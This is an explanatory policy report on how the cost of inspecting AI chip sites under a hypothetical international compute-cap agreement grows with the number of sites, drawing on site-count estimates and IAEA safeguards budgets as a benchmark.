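# How Verification Cost Grows with the Number of Supervised AI Chip Sites

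## What supervising an AI chip site involves

AI chips are specialized processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run large AI systems. Only a handful of firms can make them, so several research groups have proposed that states control advanced AI by controlling these chips. One common proposal is a compute cap, an agreed limit on how much AI computing power anyone may assemble or use for training. No such agreement is in force. If states made one, they would need inspectors to confirm that the declared chips stay where they are and do only what the agreement allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors.

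The cost of inspection depends on the number of sites as well as the number of chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A stock of one million H100-equivalents could be kept on ten campuses of 100,000 each or in a thousand buildings of 1,000 each. Each campus or building becomes a supervised site once the agreement places it under inspection. A hub is a site large enough to justify having inspectors present at all times. A small site is one that inspectors only visit at intervals or watch remotely. This report examines how the cost of verification changes as the same number of chips is spread over more sites, and how likely that spending is to catch a violation.

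Negotiators would have reasons both to concentrate chips in a few data centers and to leave them spread out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor concentration because fewer buildings would need to be brought up to the required level of security and monitoring, and owners could keep using their chips remotely, as customers of cloud providers already do. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point, which matters if monitoring fails. However, owners already keep chips in many places, and a forced move costs money and interrupts their work. Concentration also carries a security risk, because a government that expels the inspectors from a campus of 100,000 chips could start a large training run right away, whereas it would first have to connect or move chips spread across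 a hundred buildings.

### The inspector's jobs

Inspectors at a supervised site must confirm that the building matches its declared design, that the declared chips are there, that no chips enter or leave unrecorded, and that the chips are used only for permitted work.

The design check starts before the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how it works for inspectors who enforce American export rules. The company submits its inventory with serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, and logs of the chips' arrival, and the inspectors study these to learn what they should find. On site, they compare the building with the plan, because an operator could hide chips in a secret room or in one that supposedly holds no chips (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). This work grows with the number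 of sites, because a building with 200 chips needs a file, a plan and a walk-through just as one with 20,000 does, though the walk may be shorter.

Inspectors compare the number of chips with the register and check the serial numbers of a random sample against it. Reading labels is not enough, because they can be put on fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of whoever receives them, test that the equipment works, and look for tampered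 stickers. Each sampled chip then takes longer to check. The work grows mainly with the number of chips, though sampling spares inspectors from handling all of them.

Even a perfect chip count is accurate only for the day it is made. To confirm that no chips leave or arrive between visits, inspectors need continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras or their own presence that nothing has changed. An operator could also move chips during a visit into areas that the inspectors will not enter again, so Baker would have some inspectors watch the exits while others count. Most of the cost of this monitoring grows with the number of sites, because each building has its own doors and loading docks to watch and needs its own cameras. Part of it grows with the number of chips, because a larger stock produces more failures, replacements and deliveries to record.

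Permitted use is the hardest of these to confirm. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the verifier has to establish both that the declared work complied with the rules and that no undeclared work took place, whether on known or hidden chips. One method is to rerun a sample of the declared computations on a machine that both sides trust and see whether the results match. The volume of computation to check grows with the number of chips, but each site also needs its own equipment and arrangements for protecting secrets. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. Meanwhile, as Scher and Thiergart argue, more physical access for inspectors can often substitute for the missing technology. This raises the cost of supervising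 each site because inspectors have to be there in person.

As a first approximation, the yearly cost *C* of supervising *S* sites that hold *N* chips in total is

*C* = *fS* + *cN*

Here *c* is the cost of each additional chip, and *f* is the fixed yearly cost of verifying a site, however few chips it holds. The fixed cost includes the trip, the file, the walk-through and the cameras. If *N* stays constant, only the first term changes. With a purely illustrative *f* of $100,000, going from 10 sites to 1,000 then adds $99 million a year. The approximation is crude, since *f* is much larger for a hub with resident inspectors than for a building that someone visits once a year. It also leaves out the search for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first thing to become unmanageable as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

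### A draft agreement built on consolidation

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff want governments to halt progress toward superintelligent AI, published a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

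The duty to accept inspection applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips, in one place or linked by a fast network, with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An owner could keep two standard eight-chip servers unmonitored, but not three. Every covered cluster must be in a facility that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Governments have 120 days to submit a register of chip locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until the technical body has arranged certification of their destruction.

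Under the treaty text, governments may not house chips in so many locations that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order further consolidation. Scher and colleagues do not say how many locations would be too many. In their appendix, data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if operators can fit them with the necessary security and monitoring, while clusters below 1,000 would move into a manageable number of secured facilities. The appendix does not specify what happens to clusters in between. The timetable is inconsistent, since the treaty text requires every covered cluster to be consolidated within 120 days, while the appendix allows about two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

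Governments accept continuous on-site verification of how the chips in declared facilities are used. The technical body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors, on-chip mechanisms, and reruns of declared work. Scher and colleagues believe that chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, so they expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must power the chips off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must continually confirm that they stay off. Sensitive sites, such as military ones, might have more automation and fewer foreign visitors.

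Continuous verification has a high fixed cost per site, which is why consolidating chips matters so much to the plan. Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only option now feasible short of destroying the existing chips, though they think two to five years of work on chip security might make it unnecessary. Their proposal is the only one of the eight compared by Koopmanschap and Barten that includes chip consolidation as a policy, although Scher and Thiergart had suggested that it might be useful.

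### How likely and how fast

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a violation of a stated size within a stated time. The size matters because a check that would almost certainly reveal 5,000 missing chips may easily fail to reveal 50. The timeliness goal is the longest acceptable delay between a violation and its detection. It depends on breakout time, which is the time a violator needs, once it starts, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. The timeliness goal should be shorter than the breakout time by at least as long as other governments need to respond, so that they can act before the violator reaches that capability.

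For AI chips, the number of chips at a site affects breakout time directly. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second in training, which gives these times for a cluster to reach their prohibited threshold of 10^24 FLOP:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
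| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

A real breakout would probably take longer than these times, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger. But they also cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, which would shorten the time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of around a year. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Brundage contrasts this with AI, where some critical changes might take hours or even seconds, and others months, though he thinks nobody knows yet.

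The ratios between the rows hold regardless. Inspectors need to watch a hub of 100,000 chips continuously, but could visit a site with 100 chips every three months if it operates alone. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together. A hundred linked sites of 1,000 chips each would then approach the speed of the hub, and infrequent visits would be inadequate at all of them. Inspectors can therefore visit small sites less often only if they can also rule out that the sites are working together.

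### The IAEA as a yardstick

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium and let the agency inspect it. Inspectors mostly compare a facility's itemized list of its material with what they find on site. They count and weigh items, take samples for laboratories, and check seals and camera recordings. Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material from declared facilities, and typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. About 700 facilities are under these safeguards. Most undergo a full inventory once a year, which at a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two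 weeks.

The IAEA offers the longest record of any inspectorate of what it takes to check sites, including private ones, in many countries whose governments may want to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, with the strongest precedent of any method it reviews, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) matches the agency's itemized list to a hardware inventory for data centers. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no existing body could demand such an inventory, and notes that critics often dismiss the whole analogy with the IAEA because of differences in the technology, in enforceability and in the role of states.

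AI chips are in some ways easier to supervise than nuclear material. Brundage thinks the chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one because a single company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and another, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips should also be easier to count, because each is a discrete object with a serial number, while nuclear material often comes as powder, gas or scrap that inspectors have to measure, always with some error. But uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can later collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

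The main difference from nuclear inspection is that inspectors can learn much less from a chip's location. Uranium that stays in a sealed container is not being made into a bomb, but a chip in its declared rack, with its seal intact and a camera pointed at it, may be taking part in a forbidden training run. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with centrifuges, because an operator can rearrange those that make reactor fuel to make weapon-usable uranium. But Baker finds no nuclear precedent for judging compliance from code, hardware and models. The IAEA's experience is most relevant to chips that must stay powered off, which closely resemble material under seal. Where chips are running, the agency's costs correspond to only part of the work of supervision.

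Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be lower than the IAEA's inspection costs or at most ten times higher. The estimate rests on three measures, one of which is the number of inspections and sites. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while the world had perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centers, fewer of them with cutting-edge AI chips. The estimate leaves out the cost of building and running the chip mechanisms that would verify use, and it covers only large data centers, whose numbers Baker suggests governments could hold down by limiting authorizations. If a treaty covers clusters as small as 17 chips, costs could quickly rise above the estimated range unless the treaty forces the clusters' owners to consolidate.

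## How many sites there would be to supervise

Estimating the cost of inspection requires a count of AI chip sites by size, and nobody has made a complete one. Researchers roughly know the total stock of chips and can name most of the very large campuses, but the number of small clusters is largely guesswork.

### The stock and the largest campuses

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its researcher Ben Cottier estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The group derives this total from sales. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, the total covers chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), includes chips that buyers have received but not yet installed, and does not subtract retired chips. Most of the underlying estimates could be wrong by a factor of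 about 1.5 in either direction.

In July the New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, expected the number of AI chips to double roughly every nine months. At that rate, the stock would grow from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March to about 37 million in early December.

Epoch AI also tracks individual sites, which it finds through news reports, building permits and satellite images. Its *Data Centers* covers 99 sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and the next four hold between 769,000 and about 1.02 million each. These five sites have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, all 99 would hold about 17 million, and the other 94 would average about 130,000 each. These estimates are probably a little high, because the newest sites tend to have the most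 efficient chips.

Epoch AI estimates that its tracked sites held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Dividing 17 million by 46 percent again gives about 37 million for the whole stock, with a range of 22 to 57 million across the interval. Both calculations depend on Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

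So about half of the stock is at sites missing from the public data. Some of it must be on other large campuses, because Epoch AI's coverage rose from 26 percent in March to 46 percent in December as its staff added sites. Only three of the 86 sites tracked in September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI also warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. An inspectorate would start with better information because it could ask the owners. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

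### Mid-sized data centers and small clusters

For smaller sites the data are older and thinner. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that came into operation between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems that started up with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. They estimate that they captured 10 to 20 percent of the capacity that fits this definition. Coverage is very uneven, with an estimated 43 percent of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about 2 percent of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

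The analysis of how capacity is distributed uses 470 systems. If the systems missing from it had the same average size, there would have been between 2,350 and 4,700 systems in total in March 2025. The true number may be higher, since companies have more reason to announce their largest systems than their smaller ones. But several systems can share a campus, which would lower the number of sites.

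Pilz and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI chips to go into systems large enough to meet their definition. The leading system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, which put the cutoff at around 2,000. A treaty threshold in the low thousands of chips would therefore have covered most of the world's AI computing.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimates the number of data centers of every kind, most of which hold few or no AI chips. It gives 110 to 225 above 100 megawatts, another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 in total above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 100 H100s. These ranges are 70 percent confidence intervals and predate most of the AI building boom. They also exclude the smallest clusters. Three eight-chip H100 servers draw about 31 kilowatts, so a university could run them in a server room that nobody would list as a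 data center.

### How the threshold changes the count

The proposed agreements differ widely in how much computing power would trigger supervision. The draft described earlier sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would start regulating at processing speeds equivalent to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and would prohibit anything above about 10,000 and 100,000.

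The available data do not give a count of sites at each threshold, but with some assumptions they allow a range. Suppose the stock is 37 million H100-equivalents, of which the 99 tracked sites hold 17 million. Suppose also that clusters below 1,000 hold 1 to 5 percent of the stock and average 50 to 100 each, and that sites between 1,000 and 10,000 hold 5 to 15 percent and average 3,000. The rest would be in untracked sites above 10,000, which might average from 20,000 to 100,000.

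| Supervision starts at (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Share of all AI computing covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 to 1,000 | 80 to 94% |
| 1,000 | 800 to 3,000 | 95 to 99% |
| 16 | 4,500 to 40,000 | nearly 100% |

The shares for the smaller sites are guesses, chosen to fit Pilz and colleagues' expectation that large systems hold nearly all the computing power. The last row is the least certain, because halving the assumed size of a small cluster doubles the number of clusters. Still, the general pattern should hold even if the inputs are considerably wrong. Lowering the threshold from thousands of chips to tens multiplies the number of sites several times but covers only a few percent more computing power.

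The last few percent could still matter. One percent of 37 million is 370,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large data center if someone brought the chips together. A threshold of 1,000 would also let an owner keep 999 chips unsupervised, enough to reach the draft agreement's training limit in about 12 days. Whoever sets the threshold has to base it on what a violator could do with the chips below it, and the inspectorate then has to pay to supervise however many sites that threshold covers.

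A fixed threshold also covers more sites over time because chips improve. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems improved by a factor of 1.6 each year. If ordinary buyers got the same improvement, 16 H100-equivalents would fit into ten chips after one year, about six after two and four after three. Google's TPUv7 already performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so seven of them are enough to cross the threshold. Scher and colleagues say the threshold may have to fall further, for example to 8 H100-equivalents, and they chose 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible to enforce.

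### What counts as one site

Even with perfect data on where every chip is, the number of sites would depend on what counts as a site, most obviously at large campuses. Epoch AI estimates that each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 147 megawatts, including cooling. The campus has 824 megawatts for computing alone, which implies seven or eight such buildings. Inspectors could count the whole campus as one site or each building separately.

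Researchers define a site in different ways. Epoch AI treats buildings as a single data center if they share an operator or hardware owner and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. Pilz and colleagues required a contiguous campus. They considered counting each building separately, but this would have split up clusters that span several buildings. They also considered counting all chips that can train one model together as one site, at any distance, but public reports almost never describe the network links between chips.

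It makes sense to budget using both the number of campuses and the number of buildings. One team can cover all the buildings on a campus, so travel and staffing costs depend mostly on the number of campuses. The cost of cameras, seals and guarded exits depends on the number of buildings. Counting a campus of eight buildings as eight sites, each with a full fixed cost, would overstate the total, and counting it as one site would leave out most of the equipment.

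Distance matters less in deciding whether an owner has crossed the legal threshold. Pilz and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models on chips spread over several campuses. Under the draft agreement, chips in different places therefore count as one cluster if the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if a network joins them for a common task. An owner cannot escape supervision by placing small linked clusters in different towns, but a single covered cluster may require visits to several places.

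The number of sites also depends on how an agreement treats shared buildings. According to Pilz and Heim, about 40 percent of data centers are colocation facilities, where one company provides the building, power and cooling and other companies install their own hardware. Suppose three tenants in the same hall each have one eight-chip H100 server. If the agreement counts each tenant separately, none of them exceeds 16 chips and there is nothing to supervise. If it counts the whole hall, the 24 chips form a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues' wording suggests counting the whole hall, since it covers any set of chips in one place and does not mention ownership. This would also stop an owner from avoiding supervision by dividing a large cluster among several shell companies.

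Counting the hall once saves less than it appears to. Inspectors make one trip and watch one set of doors, but they still need each tenant's inventory and permission to open each tenant's cage, and they have to keep each tenant's secrets from the others. A hall with twenty tenants would probably cost much more to supervise than a hall of the same size with one tenant, but much less than twenty separate buildings.

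Stored chips can add sites that appear in no list of data centers. Scher and colleagues define a covered cluster by what its chips could do, whether or not they are switched on, so a warehouse with a few dozen new H100s would be a supervised site. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between the sale of a chip and its use. If the stock doubles every nine months, about a fifth of all chips were sold within the last three months. That would put more than seven million H100-equivalents in transit, in storage or in unfinished halls, although the table above places them all in data centers. Excluding idle chips would shorten the list of sites, but it would also let a government build up an uninspected reserve.

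### The search for undeclared sites

All of these counts concern sites that owners declare. Inspectors must also look for sites that nobody has declared, and this requires another term in the cost formula:

*C* = *fS* + *cN* + *U*

*U*, the yearly cost of the search, depends mainly on the size of the territory, the number of buildings that could hold chips, and the smallest hidden cluster inspectors want to be able to find. It does not depend directly on *S*, because a country with ten declared hubs has as many warehouses, factories and office blocks to rule out as it would with a thousand declared sites.

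Sites quickly become harder to find as they get smaller. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably still relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this to cooling equipment, the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings when seen from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with a type of air conditioning found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

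They also cite a test in which a program classified satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but the test included only four smaller ones. Large data centers can also be hard to recognize. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

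Electricity records have similar limits. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but so do many cryptocurrency mines, of which the American government has identified 137. A site with 100 H100-equivalents is hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers. If inspectors screened the records of a million such customers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have a thousand buildings to investigate even if no hidden site existed.

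No single method is sufficient, so the search has to combine several. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections (Wasil and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Baker and colleagues would also use the records of companies that supply specialized data center equipment, and would send inspectors to the sites these clues point to.

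Sales records can show how many chips are left to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner. They expect further work would leave around a million unaccounted for, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But Epoch AI's error margins are wider than a million, so the limit would only be reliable if manufacturers gave inspectors access to their records. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024.

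The costs of the search and of ordinary inspections may also fall at different times. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory onward, they only need to find the chips already hidden when the agreement began. Most of *U* would then fall in the first years, whereas visits to declared sites would continue for as long as the agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues mention starting with the largest data centers and lowering the threshold in stages. This would give intelligence services time to improve their methods, but it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

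*U* does not depend directly on the number of declared sites, but having many small ones could raise it. A delivery of AI servers to an ordinary business park is suspicious in itself if a country keeps all its AI chips in ten hubs. If the country has thousands of small sites, such deliveries happen every day, and inspectors have to compare each one with the register. More declared buildings also mean more of the hidden rooms that Baker warns about, with power and cooling already available.

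A complete register would offset some of this, because inspectors could quickly dismiss any building that appears in it with the right number of chips. But registers contain mistakes. If each of 10,000 small sites listed three more chips than it had, 30,000 listed chips would be missing, and inspectors could not tell from the register whether the cause was clerical errors or a hidden data center.

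## What the IAEA spends per facility

The cost formula requires a value for *f*, the fixed yearly cost of verifying a site. The IAEA is a natural source for one because its inspectorate is about the right size. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* lists 1,388 places under safeguards, the agency's term for its checks on nuclear material. By the estimate above, an AI agreement that started supervision at 1,000 H100-equivalents might cover 800 to 3,000 sites. The agency's public reports do not give the cost of inspecting each place, so one has to divide its spending by the number of places. The average is about €39,000 to €274,000 per site a year, depending on which spending and which places one includes.

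### Average costs in 2023

The public figures for 2023 are more complete than those for 2024. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023*, the agency spent €161.8 million on verification from its regular budget, which every member state must help fund, and €28.4 million from voluntary contributions, for a total of €190.2 million.

In the same year the IAEA had 1,367 places under safeguards. Of these, 724 were facilities such as reactors, fuel factories and storage sites. The other 643 were areas containing "locations outside facilities", such as laboratories and hospitals, which hold small amounts of nuclear material. Inspectors spent 14,302 calendar-days in the field on 3,136 activities, which included ordinary inspections, checks of a building's design and visits to other parts of a site.

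Dividing €190.2 million by each of these numbers gives about €139,000 per place, €61,000 per field activity and €13,300 per day in the field. The average place had 2.3 field activities, which took 10.5 days in total. At the exchange rate in the agency's 2024 accounts, €139,000 is about $151,000, roughly 50% more than the $100,000 used in the earlier example of the formula.

A day of inspection costs more than €13,300, because calendar-days in the field include travel and rest. If these took up a third of the time, which is only a guess, an inspector-day at a site would cost about €20,000.

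The number of places is also inexact, because the 643 are accounting areas, and one area can contain several laboratories or hospitals. The number of separate addresses is therefore higher than 1,367 and the cost per address lower than €139,000, though the totals do not show by how much. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem counting campuses and shared data centers.

### How the average changes with what one counts

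*The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) gives a broader measure of cost, putting the full expense of nuclear verification in 2023 at €198.3 million. This total includes voluntary contributions and a share of the agency's common services, and it spreads the price of equipment over the years inspectors use it. The table shows the averages for each measure of cost.

| Average cost in 2023 | Regular budget only (€161.8 million) | With voluntary money (€190.2 million) | Full expense (€198.3 million) |
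|---|---|---|---|
| Per place (1,367) | €118,000 | €139,000 | €145,000 |
| Per facility, if other locations cost nothing (724) | €223,000 | €263,000 | €274,000 |
| Per field activity (3,136) | €52,000 | €61,000 | €63,000 |
| Per calendar-day in the field (14,302) | €11,300 | €13,300 | €13,900 |

The estimate depends much more on which places are counted than on which spending is counted. Assuming that hospital laboratories cost nothing to inspect is too extreme, but it may be closer to the truth than assuming that they cost as much as a nuclear reactor. If an area with small locations costs a tenth as much as a facility, the €190.2 million works out at about €241,000 per facility and €24,000 per area. If it costs a quarter as much, the figures are €215,000 and €54,000. The cost per facility is fairly stable, but the cost per area depends almost entirely on a ratio that the IAEA does not publish.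 That ratio matters here because a university server room with 24 chips is probably more like a hospital laboratory than a reactor.

Facilities also differ greatly. At the upper end of Baker's estimate, ten inspectors spend two weeks on a large plant's inventory, or 140 days in the field, which comes to nearly €1.9 million at the average daily cost. If only 20 plants needed this much time, they would use a fifth of all field days, and the other places would average 8.5 days instead of 10.5. The most demanding cases, such as Iran's enrichment plants and Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, raise the average further above the cost of a typical place. Closed facilities probably lower it. The IAEA includes them in the count and keeps applying safeguards until it has confirmed that they are decommissioned, so they still require some work.

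The amount of inspection also depends on the country. By 2023 the agency had collected enough evidence in 70 states to conclude that all nuclear material there was in peaceful use, and had then inspected those states less often and less intensively. An AI inspectorate would start without any such history, so it would probably have to inspect more often in its first years than the IAEA does now, even at sites that are similarly difficult to inspect.

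The totals also do not represent the cost of inspecting the whole nuclear industry. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept inspections voluntarily, and the IAEA applied safeguards at only ten facilities across all five. Under an AI agreement, many of the most important sites would be in the United States and China. The IAEA has little experience of routinely inspecting whole industries in countries this powerful, so its average cost per facility is a poor guide to what that would cost.

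### What a day in the field pays for

A day in the field costs more than €13,000, of which travel is only a small part. In 2024, the IAEA spent €11.5 million on travel for nuclear verification, or about 5 percent of a total expense of €214.1 million. Even if all of it went on inspections, travel would cost only €780 per field day. Salaries and benefits came to €147.8 million, or 69 percent, and depreciation of equipment, software and buildings came to €22.8 million, or 11 percent.

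Most of the IAEA's safeguards staff are not inspectors. The agency employed 848 people for safeguards in 2023, while an IAEA brochure describes a core group of over 275 inspectors. The other staff include analysts who examine states' accounting reports, samples and satellite images. Dividing 14,302 field days among the inspectors gives about 52 days each per year. Inspectors spend the rest of the year on work such as training, preparation and reports.

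Much of this work has little to do with visits. In 2023 IAEA inspectors did no fieldwork in North Korea, because its government did not let them in. The IAEA still bought and studied satellite images of the country, maintained equipment and prepared inspectors for a possible return. The €190.2 million includes these costs, so the average spreads them over field days in other countries. The agency also evaluates information about many states that have hardly any nuclear material. At the end of 2024, 99 states had a simplified arrangement intended for countries with minimal or no nuclear activities.

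The average of €139,000 combines all three terms of the cost formula: the fixed cost of each site, some cost that grows with the amount of material, such as laboratory analysis, and part of the search for undeclared activities. Using it as *f* and then adding *cN* and *U* would count some of the same work twice.

Sending an existing inspectorate to one more place would cost roughly €39,000, if the place takes the average 10.5 field days. The 2023 salary total of €132.8 million, divided by 848 staff, is about €157,000 per person. If an inspector costs the same as the average employee and spends 52 days in the field, each of those days costs about €3,000 in salary. Travel adds €730, the 2023 average, bringing the total to around €3,700 per field day.

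The IAEA's experience gives roughly €39,000 for an additional place in an established system and €139,000 for a place in a system that has to cover all its own costs. The lower figure is probably near the minimum, since it leaves out new equipment and extra work at headquarters. It also applies only to small additions. An inspectorate that added ten places to a thousand could probably cope with the same analysts and laboratories, but if it added another thousand it would need more of nearly everything, and the full average would be a better guide. The higher figure is more relevant to a new AI inspectorate, apart from the double counting.

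The full expense for 2024 was €154,000 per place and €14,500 per field day, up 6 and 5 percent respectively from 2023. Only part of this increase reflects the cost of inspection. In 2023 the agency limited its future spending on retired employees' health insurance, which reduced that year's recorded expenses by €20.5 million across all its programs, and the 2024 accounts had no such reduction. Regular spending per place was about €118,000 in both years.

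### A growing workload under a budget ceiling

An older IAEA leaflet, hosted by the American Nuclear Society, lets us compare these figures over time. It appears to describe 2018, because it reports 134 states with additional protocols, the agreements that give inspectors wider access to information and places. Its financial figure may be budgeted rather than actual spending. The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

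| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places under safeguards | 1,314 | 1,367 | 1,388 | +6% |
| Field activities | 3,011 | 3,136 | 3,155 | +5% |
| Calendar-days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | 14,777 | +9% |
| Significant quantities | 212,814 | 235,939 | 240,530 | +13% |
| Regular budget, € million | 138.6 | 161.8 | 164.4 | +19% |

Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a fifth over these six years, so the regular budget hardly grew in real terms. The budget per place rose by about 12 percent before inflation but fell by 6 to 8 percent after adjusting for it. The IAEA writes that its financial resources have not kept up with the amount of material and the number of places under safeguards, and that it has had to become more efficient.

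The table offers weak evidence about how effort grows. Field days increased by 9 percent, more than the number of places (6 percent) but less than the amount of material (13 percent), as one would expect if effort depended on both. But changes in technology, politics and the mix of facilities could have produced the same pattern, and six years is too short a period to separate these causes.

The budget is flat mainly because member states have long preferred zero real growth, which means that it rises only as fast as prices. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2024–2025* (IAEA), the director general proposed zero real growth "again", despite rising demand for the agency's work and exceptionally high energy prices. The agency therefore has to fund any new task by saving elsewhere. In the 2025 budget, the IAEA listed savings across all its programs, including a cut of 27.9 full-time posts.

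The director general proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027 as well, but this time member states agreed only to zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros regardless of inflation. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification out of €442.1 million for the whole agency. Compared with the original proposal, the agency loses 3.8 percent a year, or €51 million over the two years. If verification bears a proportional share, it loses about €20 million, enough for 1,500 field days at the 2023 average cost.

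In May 2026 the European Union, which supports the IAEA's work, warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that repeated budgets with zero nominal growth amount to real cuts and will eventually affect that work. It expected safeguards to need more money because the IAEA has a legal duty to inspect a growing number of facilities. It still supported the 2027 budget update, in the spirit of consensus.

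Governments also pay late. At the end of 2024 they owed the IAEA €48.8 million in regular contributions, or 11.5 percent of that year's assessment. The European Union linked such delays to repeated cash shortages and supported increasing the reserve to one month of the regular budget, or about €37 million. An AI inspectorate would need a similar reserve. Without one, a government planning a violation might be able to force it to cancel visits by withholding its contribution.

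Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. They paid for 15 percent of verification spending in 2023, and the increase over 2022 came mainly from the logistics of inspecting in Ukraine during the war. This money can arrive quickly in an emergency, but it is hard to fund a permanent staff with it. The agency's total revenue from voluntary contributions fell from €280 million in 2023 to €248 million in 2024. A donor could also use its contribution to influence what the inspectors do, or threaten to withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

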